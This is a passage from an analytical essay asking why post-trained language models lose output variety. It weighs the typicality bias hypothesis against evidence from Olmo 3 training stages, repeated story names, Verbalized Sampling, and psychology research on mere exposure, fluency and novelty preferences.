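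Tuning does not change the relative odds of two responses with equal rewards, so optimisation still needs a difference in reward to amplify. But a reward model rarely gives two jokes exactly the same score. A gap of 0.2 could come from raters' taste for familiar text, as the typicality bias view holds, but it could also come from length, careless ratings or the reward model's own errors. The typicality bias view does make the more specific prediction that the response the base model already favoured will tend to win.

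Changing the objective can restore variety without new ratings. GX-Chen and colleagues set a quality threshold and adjust the rewards above it so that all responses that pass are equally likely in the exact solution. In their experiments, this made outputs better and more varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards.

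These remedies show that the objective matters, but not that raters are unbiased. The threshold method removes every difference in reward among the responses that pass, including any bonus for familiarity, so it could work whether or not raters had a typicality bias. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a term that makes the model match the raters' split, so a 55 to 45 preference among raters stays 55 to 45 in the model's outputs. In two small models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. A model that matched raters exactly would reproduce any slight typicality bias they had, but would not amplify it.

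### When models lose their variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the outputs of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, were at each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of the model on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, and sampled 16 outputs for each prompt. Their four measures covered differences in wording, differences in meaning, logical disagreement between outputs, and the effective number of distinct outputs.

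The models belong to three lines, all with the same base model:

- Think, which reasons at length before answering, had SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct, which answers directly, started from the Think model as it stood after SFT. It then had its own SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by the same two later stages.
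- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much variety in meaning each line lost or gained, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

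Most of Think's loss of variety came before any preference tuning, while DPO played a much larger part in Instruct's. Instruct's 38-point loss after SFT is also misleading, because it inherited Think's much larger loss and then regained some variety, probably from its broader examples.

Think and Instruct ended up with similar amounts of variety despite losing it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but perhaps not how far. DPO may have removed little variety from Think only because little was left to remove. If so, preference tuning might remove any variety that a developer preserved by broadening the SFT examples. The loss at each stage is therefore a poor measure of how much that stage contributes to the final sameness.

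RL-Zero is a problem for the claim that maximising reward is enough to cause collapse. It was trained with no KL penalty, yet it kept nearly all of the base model's variety. However, its rewards did not cover creative writing, so they did little to favour one story over another. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety on the same story prompts, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning did narrow outputs where its rewards applied directly. On a set of school maths problems, this stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct.

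Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, as the quality view would predict. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring variety among correct outputs only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, while on one coding test less than 10% did. They could not make the same check for stories, which have no correct answer. In stories, Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting different words alone would have missed the loss.

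Training on examples can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how often two answers from a model match and how often two people's answers match. Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models tested on survey questions gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough training on people's answers, all four came close to the human rate on all three surveys. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than human solutions and others with less, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

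If SFT mainly copies the variety in its examples, Think probably lost so much variety because its examples came from only two models. Karouzos and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their data. However, Instruct's SFT also started from a model that had already been through Think's SFT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more sources.

Other researchers have found that the largest loss of variety occurs during preference tuning. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a study by Liu found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing. Kirk and colleagues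 found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. These results need not conflict with those for Olmo 3, since its model lines also differed so much from one another. But they rule out a general claim that variety is already gone before preference tuning begins.

Some sameness may predate post-training, but the evidence for this is weak. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 markers of style, such as bullet points and the phrase "delve into". Both versions used many of these markers far more or less often than people do, and tuning made no statistically significant difference. But the average score rose after tuning in three of the four pairs, including about thirteenfold in one, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that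 tuning has no effect.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched the training data for the source of one repeated pattern. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half featured a lighthouse.

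These words are rare in human writing. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of recent novels and 4 times per million in the fiction from Olmo 3's pre-training data. In the models' stories, it appears 2,428 times per million. This appears to conflict with the typicality bias view, which predicts that tuning will favour what the base model already found likely. But typicality also depends on the prompt. A base model might give "Elias" a high probability in a story with no set subject, even though the name is rare overall. Testing this would require measuring the base model's probabilities for such stories.

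Olmo 3's post-training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the same words. They found them in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, but at every stage it was far lower than in the models' own stories, so something must have amplified the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice.

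The higher share in the DPO data does not establish that preferences favoured lighthouse stories, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen story in each pair. If the rejected stories mentioned Elias just as often, the pairs would not have trained the model to favour him. Some of Olmo 3's preference pairs also came from the judgments of GPT models, so even a clear preference for Elias would not necessarily be a human one. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, which would be the direct way to test whether those documents caused the pattern.

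### Raters' taste in the example answers

A loss of variety during SFT does not rule out typicality bias, because raters may have influenced the examples. In an early case, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 collapsed onto the answer 97 when users asked for a random number between 0 and 100. People initially blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, reported that the next model, which did have RLHF, did not collapse on the same request. One reader replied that the newer model was much more repetitive when writing poetry. Whichever model was worse, fine-tuning on highly rated samples also trains a model on raters' preferences, even if it is not called preference tuning.

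How much this narrows the examples depends on how developers select them. Suppose a model gives A and B equally often, raters compare two samples at a time and prefer A 55% of the time, and the developers keep each winner. Only half of the pairs contain both responses, so A's share of the examples rises from 50% to just 52.5%. If the developers instead use a reward model that always scores A slightly higher, and keep the best of 16 samples, B is kept only when all 16 samples are B, which happens about once in 65,000 times. A slight preference among raters could therefore remove nearly all variety from an SFT dataset, but only if the selection method greatly amplified it.

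Raters' taste could also reach a model through training examples written by other models, as may have happened with Tülu 3. Olmo 3's examples likewise came largely from fully trained assistants, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. If raters' taste can enter at any stage, finding the stage where variety falls cannot confirm or refute the typicality bias view.

One-sided training examples can also narrow a model without any influence from raters' taste. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas about cultural values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to a group. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before completing one pass through the training data. This happened for both sides of all six values tested, even when the base model had leaned the other way.

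### Why restoring variety does not identify the cause

The best-known remedy for sameness is Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues. The user asks a model for several responses and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The method needs no further training. Zhang and colleagues found that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary request did, and that in one test it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

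They argue that this happens because the model collapses onto different answers for different prompts. The most likely response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most likely response to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. When they asked the model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for a distribution of states instead, the probabilities it wrote down closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

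The success of Verbalized Sampling is good evidence that tuned models can still produce much of the variety missing from their usual answers, but it does not show why that variety went missing. Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why the method works starts with a model that has already collapsed, and it would apply equally well if the collapse came from raters' taste, narrow SFT examples or a low β. They acknowledge that SFT and rigid chat templates can also limit variety.

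Dierking and colleagues' experiment makes this clearer because they chose the cause themselves, by training their models on one side of each dilemma. Some models that no longer picked the other side from a list could still argue for it in their own words when told to. A prompt brought back a missing view even though typicality bias had played no part in removing it.

Verbalized Sampling may also work partly because it asks for a list. Each new item depends on the items already written, and a list that repeated the same joke five times would be a poor answer. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the most varied answers by asking a model to list as many valid answers as possible in one prompt, rather than one or two at a time. So the improvement need not depend on recovering the base model's probabilities.

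Prompting can reduce repetition even when its cause is unknown. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that names repeated 89% less on average when a model wrote a story with blanks for the names and then used Verbalized Sampling to propose them. That reduction is useful whether the overuse of "Elias" comes from raters' taste, a few thousand training stories or an attempt to avoid copyrighted characters.

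A prompt's failure to change a model's answers doesn't reliably show the cause of sameness either. As Dierking and colleagues continued training their models, the models became harder to steer towards the opposing view and often could no longer tell which answer matched the view in the instructions. Training them further on only that recognition task restored much of the lost ability, but their usual answers stayed mostly one-sided.

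## Whether people like text because it is easy to process

Zhang and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why raters would favour typical text. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, and to like things that are easy to process. But psychologists have studied both tendencies mostly with nonsense words, shapes and faces, which are very different from the page-long answers that raters often compare.

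### Liking what one has seen before

The psychologist Robert Zajonc published the classic experiments in 1968. In one, he told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words, then showed them invented seven-letter words for about two seconds at a time. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. He also included two words that the person had never seen. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. The words shown most often differed from person to person, so pleasant-sounding words alone could not explain the result.

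Practice at pronouncing the words might have explained this, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with imitation Chinese characters, which people only looked at. He also used yearbook photographs of men and asked how much people thought they would like each man. Average ratings moved from slightly below the neutral point of 3 to slightly above it:

| What people saw | Never seen | Seen 25 times |
|---|---|---|
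| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Imitation Chinese characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 |

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. The familiarity bonus in Zhang and colleagues' formula is also logarithmic. The logarithm also explains why other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. As Zajonc pointed out, ten more encounters hardly matter for a word someone has already met a thousand times.

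In 1989 Robert Bornstein combined the results of 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in liking. The effect was strongest for unfamiliar things shown briefly, and liking usually peaked within 10 to 20 exposures.

In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then fall with repeated exposure. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. The formula can't represent the fall, because a logarithm only rises. A rater who has seen the coffee mugging pun forty times may be tired of it, yet the formula gives the most familiar joke the largest bonus.

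Some large or careful studies have found that repetition has little or no effect on liking. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (De Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) tested about a thousand students with meaningless outlines. Twenty exposures raised the pleasantness of outlines that students consciously saw by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but had no effect on outlines kept from awareness. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically reliable, though a second experiment with faces also found an effect only with awareness. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes another study with faces, which found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition using procedures that had produced the effect before. Chenier reported in a doctoral dissertation that bored participants show no exposure effect, and people who rate chatbot responses for hours seem likely to be bored.

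### From ease to liking

*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) explains the exposure effect through processing fluency, the felt ease with which a person takes something in. People recognise a thing more quickly when they have seen it before. Quick recognition feels mildly pleasant, perhaps because it signals that the thing is safe or that the mind is making progress. People then mistake this pleasure for a reaction to the thing itself and judge it more favourably.

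Activity in facial muscles suggests that people take pleasure in things that are easy to process. Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded electrical activity in people's facial muscles as they looked at pictures. Pictures that were easier to process produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling within three seconds, before people gave any rating. Ease of processing made no difference to activity in the muscle used for frowning.

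If people like things because they are easy to process, they should like something more when it is made easier to see, even without repetition. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (1998). They showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird, and flashed an outline just before each picture, too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and rated the picture prettier.

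A later experiment by Reber and Schwarz suggests that such effects can be short-lived. People preferred circles that stood out sharply from the background when they saw them for up to three seconds, but not when they saw them for ten, which was long enough to see even the faint circles easily.

In the last step of the theory, people credit the pleasure to the object, so the effect should fade when they can attribute the pleasure to something else. Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested this by showing a word before each picture. People liked a picture of a lock more after the related word "key" than after an unrelated word. The researchers then played strange background music. They told some people that it might affect how easily things came to mind, and these people still preferred the pictures that followed related words. They told others that it might affect their feelings about the pictures,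 and the preference disappeared. People apparently rely on the pleasant feeling rather than the ease itself, and they disregard the feeling once they have another explanation for it. A rater comparing two jokes usually has no such explanation, so any pleasure from easy reading is likely to count in a joke's favour.

Reber and colleagues add that ease of processing increases liking more when it is unexpected. A clear explanation of quantum mechanics should therefore gain more from being easy to read than an equally clear recipe.

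However, ease may not be the main reason that exposure increases liking. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that repeated things stand out from their surroundings, and that people like what stands out. In their experiments, salience explained more of the effect than ease did. When people had seen something nine times, they liked it more if they had seen the alternatives less often, while the number of exposures itself made no significant difference. The two theories could predict opposite choices by raters. After several stock puns, a rater might prefer another one because typical text is easier to read, or an unusual joke because it stands out.

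### Plain words, repeated claims and rhymes

Experiments on wording are closer to what raters do. In one that Zajonc cites, people chose the more pleasant word in each of 108 pairs of words that sound alike. They picked the more common word 59% of the time. But common words also tend to mean nicer things. Zajonc found a correlation of 0.83 between how often an adjective appears in print and how much people would like a person it described. The choices may therefore have reflected meaning as much as familiarity.

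Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tried to make text more complex without changing its meaning. He took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus. For a middle version, he replaced only every third word. Each of 71 Stanford students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence in the decision. On a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance, the originals averaged 0.67, the middle versions −0.17 and the most complex versions −2.1.

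Replacing words using a thesaurus can also make writing worse because the new words may not quite fit, so Oppenheimer compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers of the simpler one rated the author's intelligence higher on a seven-point scale, at 6.5 versus 5.6 if they knew that Descartes was the author and 4.7 versus 4.0 if they did not. But the simpler translation may just have been the better one.

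Oppenheimer's third experiment dealt with both problems by using the thesaurus to replace the long words in part of a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent than the original's, by 4.80 to 4.26, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. If careless substitution were the whole explanation, the simplified version should also have done worse than the original.

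The statistical support for these results is weak. Oppenheimer reports p-values below 0.05 for the effect of complexity in the essay and Descartes experiments, but his test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The p-value for the dissertation experiment is almost exactly 0.05. All three experiments found an effect in the same direction, but they involved fewer than 200 students in total, so the true effect could be much smaller than reported.

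Ease of processing also affects whether people believe a statement. People judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before, and Reber and Schwarz found the same effect when the text was easy to read. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that rhyming sayings seem truer than ones that don't rhyme.

Zhang and colleagues estimate typicality bias by comparing responses that raters scored as equally correct. If familiar wording makes a response seem more accurate, the correctness scores already contain some of the bias. For example, when two answers are equally accurate but raters score the conventional one higher for correctness, the comparison leaves that pair out, and the estimate of the bias could be too low.

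### What carries over to raters

Most text that raters judge is new to them, so Gordon and Holyoak's 1983 experiments are a better model of typicality than simple repetition is. The researchers showed people strings of letters that followed the rules of an artificial grammar, then asked how much they liked some new strings. People preferred the new strings that followed the rules. A base model's log-likelihood likewise measures how well a new text fits the patterns of earlier ones. Letter strings have no content, however, while a response does, and a rater's reaction to that content may outweigh the pleasure of a familiar pattern.

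Ink and contrast probably have little effect on raters, who have plenty of time to make out the words, but difficult wording slows a reader down throughout the text. Oppenheimer's first two groups of students had a week to fill in their questionnaires, so his results with them did not depend on time pressure.

Other information can matter much more than how easy a text is to process. In the Descartes experiment, knowing the author's name raised the intelligence ratings by about 1.7 points, roughly twice the effect of the simpler translation. A rater who sees that one program runs and the other crashes is unlikely to choose the broken one for its familiar style. Ease should therefore matter most when the responses are otherwise about equally good, which is also when Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to decide the choice.

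Familiarity can decide a choice when people have very little other information. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Headlines win elections*, asked people to follow share prices through 40 pages of an invented newspaper. Headlines on the same pages named a politician, either Smith or Jones, and one name appeared in nearly all of them. In a mock election afterwards, about 80% voted for the frequent name when the news had been neutral or mildly positive, and about 63% did when good and bad news balanced. When the news was clearly negative, there was no strong preference. Choosing between two names resembles a rater's choice between two responses, but ease of processing may not explain the votes. People also thought the frequent candidate was more active and assertive, so they may have reasoned that a politician who is always in the news must be energetic.

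Warning raters about the bias might not correct it. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, a text was hard to read for an obvious but irrelevant reason. Readers overcompensated for the difficulty, which biased their judgments in the opposite direction. Raters who know that familiar text is easy to read might similarly mark down good conventional answers.

The weakest step in the argument is from ease to typicality, because typical text can be hard to read, as legalese is. Oppenheimer's original sociology abstract may be another example, since long words are normal in dissertations. If so, his readers preferred the less typical version. In the essay experiment, the thesaurus substitutions probably made the text both harder to read and less typical, so the results fit a preference for either ease or typicality. The research on fluency therefore supports a typicality bias only where likely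 text is also easy to read. Researchers could test whether raters respond to ease or typicality by giving them pairs in which the likelier response takes longer to read.

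## Whether people prefer the most typical thing or something slightly new

Psychologists have also studied typicality directly, by asking people how much they like average and unusual examples of faces, birds, chairs and other things. In some studies people prefer the most average example, as the typicality bias view predicts, and in others they prefer a slightly unusual one.

### The appeal of the average

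In 1990 Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman used a computer to average photographs of faces and asked adults to rate the results. The adults found the averaged faces more attractive than almost all the individual faces used to make them, and averages of more faces got higher ratings. Jamin Halberstadt and Gillian Rhodes found a similar preference for average dogs, wristwatches and birds, so the cause is probably more general than one explanation offered for faces, that an average face is a sign of a healthy mate.

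In 2006, Winkielman and colleagues tested why people prefer typical things, using random dot patterns that differed in how closely they resembled a prototype, the central example of a category. The closer a pattern was to the prototype, the faster people categorised it and the more they liked it. Ease of processing explained part of this preference, but some of it remained after the researchers controlled for ease. A rater might therefore prefer typical text even when it is no easier to read.

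*From likely to likable* (2020) argues that people like a face more when it is more typical, as measured by its log-likelihood, a measure also used in research on language models. People seem to learn the average against which they judge faces. In four experiments reported in *Statistical learning shapes face evaluation*, people judged faces more negatively the further the faces were from a learned average. If text works the same way, raters' preferences depend on how typical a response is of what they have read, which may differ from a base model's training data.

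A computed measure can also miss what people mean by typical. In *Incomplete faces are completed using a more average face*, a study of 60 faces, attractiveness correlated at 0.72 with how typical people thought a face was, but at only 0.10 with typicality calculated from the face's shape. The two measures of typicality barely agreed. The calculation may have left out something people notice, or people may tend to call attractive faces typical. Log-likelihood is also a computed measure, so it could be a poor guide to which jokes a rater finds typical.

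Some departures from the average evidently make a face more attractive. *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space* describes a study by Perrett and colleagues in which the average of 60 faces was less attractive than the average of the 15 most attractive ones.

### How typicality and novelty can both increase liking

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed the best-known theory of moderate novelty in the early 1970s. He argued that novel and complex things arouse people, and that people like a moderate amount of arousal. Too little novelty is dull and too much is unpleasant, so a graph of liking against novelty is shaped like an upside-down U. A related idea, called optimal distinctiveness or optimal novelty, is that successful products are new enough to interest people but familiar enough to make sense.

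In *'Most Advanced, Yet Acceptable'*, Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003) reached a similar conclusion about consumer products without assuming a curve. Typicality and novelty each increased liking when the other was held constant. This was true for both experts and non-experts, and also when the researchers measured typicality as a product's average similarity to others of its kind.

It may seem odd that both can help, since a more novel product is usually less typical. Suppose that people's liking for a kettle is simply its typicality plus its novelty:

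| Kettle | Typicality | Novelty | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Standard shape, new material | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| New shape, ordinary handle | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Radical | 2 | 8 | 10 |

People prefer the more novel of the two standard-shaped kettles, which are equally typical, and the more typical of the last two, which are equally novel. Typicality alone hardly predicts liking (the correlation is 0.19), and neither does novelty alone, because more typical kettles are usually less novel. A graph of liking against typicality alone has a hump that peaks at a typicality of 4.

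*The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* suggests that typical things satisfy a need for safety and novel things a need to explore. A joke could satisfy both needs with a conventional set-up and an unexpected punchline, but log-likelihood combines the two parts into one number. If novelty were just the opposite of typicality, and both contributed equally to liking, their effects would cancel out and people would like everything equally. Testing this account on text therefore requires a measure of novelty other than low likelihood.

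### Quick reactions and longer thought

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, Graf and Landwehr (2015) try to reconcile the conflicting findings by separating two stages of judgment. The first is automatic, and many judgments end there. People feel pleasure when something is easier to take in than they expected and displeasure when it is harder.

Some people go on to think about what they have seen, especially if it was difficult and they want to understand it. They find it interesting if it starts to make sense, confusing if it remains difficult, and boring if it was easy all along. Pleasure and interest can both lead people to say they like something.

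Applied to jokes, the theory predicts different reactions from hurried and careful raters:

| Joke | Hurried rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stock pun | Pleasure | Boredom |
| Unusual, but makes sense on reflection | Displeasure | Interest |
| Never makes sense | Displeasure | Confusion |

If typical text is easy to read, the theory predicts that hurried raters will like text more the more typical it is. Careful raters should most like text that is unusual but still understandable. Raters given extra time will be careful only if they also want to get more out of the text. The theory also implies that raters scrutinize a stock answer less than an odd one, because an easy first impression gives them little reason to keep thinking. It covers only aesthetic judgments, not judgments of what something says or does, so it should apply better to poems than to tax advice.

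In *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, Graf and Landwehr (2017) tested the theory on 424 people using nine abstract pictures. Some people gave a gut reaction to each picture, while others first had to think up a title for it. People found pictures more pleasing when they were easier to take in, though the link was weaker among those who thought up titles. Interest was about the same for easy and difficult pictures. As predicted, people were more interested in pictures that became easier to take in during the experiment. But thinking up titles did not increase interest in difficult pictures any more than in easy ones.

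In a second experiment, 502 people judged typical and unusual chairs, lamps and bicycles. Some appeared against deliberately odd backgrounds, such as a chair in a park, to make people think harder. People found the typical chairs and lamps more attractive overall, and found the unusual ones more interesting only against the odd backgrounds. Pleasure affected attractiveness more than interest did.

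The unusual bicycles scored higher than the typical ones on every measure and against both kinds of background. Graf and Landwehr then left bicycles out of the main analysis, suggesting that people had judged them by function. This may be right, but dropping one of three products after seeing its results makes the experiment less convincing. The experiment also compared only two levels of typicality, so it could not show whether preference peaks at a moderate level.

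Other studies give better evidence that active thought matters. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) found that people came to like challenging portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they only looked at them repeatedly. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, Van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015) cite a study in which people preferred familiar Van Gogh paintings, but this preference weakened when they looked for longer.

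People's choices also depend on the question they are asked. In an experiment by Paul Silvia that Graf and Landwehr describe, one group chose the most pleasant of a set of random shapes and another chose the most interesting. People who felt able to understand complex art chose more complex shapes when asked for the most interesting, but not when asked for the most pleasant. A rater asked which of two jokes is better could have either quality in mind.

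### Songs and stories

Berger and Packard (2018), in *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, studied choices made outside the laboratory and found that songs were more popular when their lyrics differed more from the rest of their genre. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Climb the Charts, Write Lyrics That Stand Out*, they took 1,879 songs from Billboard's download charts in seven genres and compared the topics of each song's lyrics with the average for its genre. The link remained after they accounted for radio airplay, the artist and the complexity of the language.

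Berger and Packard also examined 410 songs that were on two genre charts at the same time. These songs were generally more popular in the genre where their lyrics stood out more. This is their strongest evidence, because a song's quality is the same on both charts. The effect was modest, though. According to MSI's *Insights on Popularity*, lyrics that were 16% more distinctive went with a rise of one chart position. Unusual topics helped, but unusual style, measured by small words such as prepositions and conjunctions, made no difference.

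*What Makes Popular Culture Popular?* examined nearly 27,000 songs from Billboard's Hot 100 and found that somewhat distinctive songs were more likely to reach the top of the chart, while songs too much like their peers did worse.

Both studies covered only songs that had already reached the charts. Yu, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Unique in what sense?*, studied 51,411 songs, most of which were not hits, and found the opposite. Songs with unusual lyrics or an unusual sound were less popular on Spotify, while unusual chords made no difference. The effect was also small, as songs with lyrics one standard deviation more unusual were about 3% less popular. Familiar themes and repetition explained roughly a quarter of this link.

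The same song did better on the chart where it was more unusual, which differences in quality between songs would not explain. Unusual songs may still rarely reach the charts but do well when they get there, perhaps because they have to be better than conventional ones to succeed at all.

Fan fiction is closer to what raters read. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Jing, DeDeo and Ahn in which more novel stories were mostly less popular, although some results were U-shaped, with moderately novel stories the least popular. Fan fiction readers want more about characters they already know, so they may be unusually fond of familiar stories.

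Popularity also differs from a rating. Listeners choose a song knowing many others, so a distinctive song can give them something they lack. A rater who sees only two jokes has less reason to value one for being different.

### A curve that fits almost any result

An upside-down U can fit nearly all of these findings, which is a strength but also makes it hard to disprove. A defender can say that nothing in a study was novel enough to pass the peak if liking rises with novelty, or that everything was already past it if liking falls. Forsythe, Street and Helmy (2016), in *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty*, criticise Berlyne's theory because researchers cannot determine where the peak is. They also cite evidence that the relation between complexity and beauty is much closer to a straight line after controlling for familiarity.

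A study that covers a wide range of novelty is a fairer test. In Yu and colleagues' data, a curve fitted no better than a straight line. They did find a bend for unusual sound, but popularity fell along the whole curve instead of rising first. The U-shaped results for fan fiction are also hard to explain with an upside-down U, wherever its peak is.

Researchers could also make Graf and Landwehr's theory fit either pattern by assuming that people were hurried whenever liking rose steadily with typicality and careful whenever it peaked at moderate typicality. To test the theory fairly, they would have to decide who counts as hurried before seeing the ratings.

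### A rising line or a hump

If raters simply prefer prototypes, ratings of equally good texts should rise steadily with log-likelihood. Berlyne's theory predicts that ratings peak at moderate likelihood. Hekkert and colleagues' findings imply that likelihood alone may predict little, but that ratings should rise with both typicality and novelty when researchers measure the two separately. Graf and Landwehr's theory predicts a steady rise with likelihood for hurried raters and a peak at moderate likelihood for careful ones.

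Zhang and colleagues' reward formula assumes that reward rises steadily with typicality. If reward instead peaks at moderate typicality, α would in effect be positive for unlikely text and negative for the most likely text, and tuning could favour a different joke. Suppose the base model tells four coffee jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and raters like the moderately unusual third joke best. Its reward is 0.1 higher than those of the second and fourth jokes and 0.2 higher than that of the first. With β at 0.1, the tuned model tells the jokes about 13%, 28%, 50% and 9% of the time.

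If people most prefer jokes that are slightly new, tuning would still concentrate on one joke, but no longer on the one the base model is most likely to produce. Such a preference therefore explains the repetition of stock jokes only if those jokes are close to the level of typicality people like most.

If people's preference peaks at moderate typicality, that peak is hard to see in ordinary preference data. When nearly all the candidate responses fall on one side of it, ratings will rise or fall steadily with typicality. A single average slope, such as Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α, would not reveal the peak either. Differences in quality can also produce a peak, since generated text tends to be worse at both extremes of likelihood.

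Graf and Landwehr's theory suggests a more direct test. Researchers could show two groups of raters the same set of equally good responses, ranging widely in likelihood. One group would have only a few seconds for each response, and the other would have to explain what the writer was trying to do before rating it. If ratings rose with likelihood in the first group but peaked at intermediate likelihood in the second, that would mean the strength of typicality bias depends partly on how developers instruct and pay their raters.

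## Whether likelihood predicts ratings when quality is equal

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence that raters favour typical text for its own sake comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One in-house model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 raters in the United States scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*).

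### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They calculated each response's average log-likelihood per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well the difference in likelihood predicted which response had the higher helpfulness score. The model's slope is their estimate of α.

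They also ran the analysis on 28,283 pairs, whether or not the correctness scores matched, and adjusted for the difference in correctness.

| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds of being rated more helpful, per standard deviation of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 times higher |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 times higher |
| All, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 times higher |
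| All, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 times higher |

The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the matched pairs, one standard deviation works out to a gap of about 0.6 in average log-likelihood, which means each token in the more likely response is about 1.8 times as probable on average. With a gap of that size, the more likely response gets the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time.

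Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as slightly smaller in the full set. That is true of α, but the odds per standard deviation are higher there because the gaps in likelihood are about twice as large. Responses with equal correctness scores are probably more alike in other ways too.

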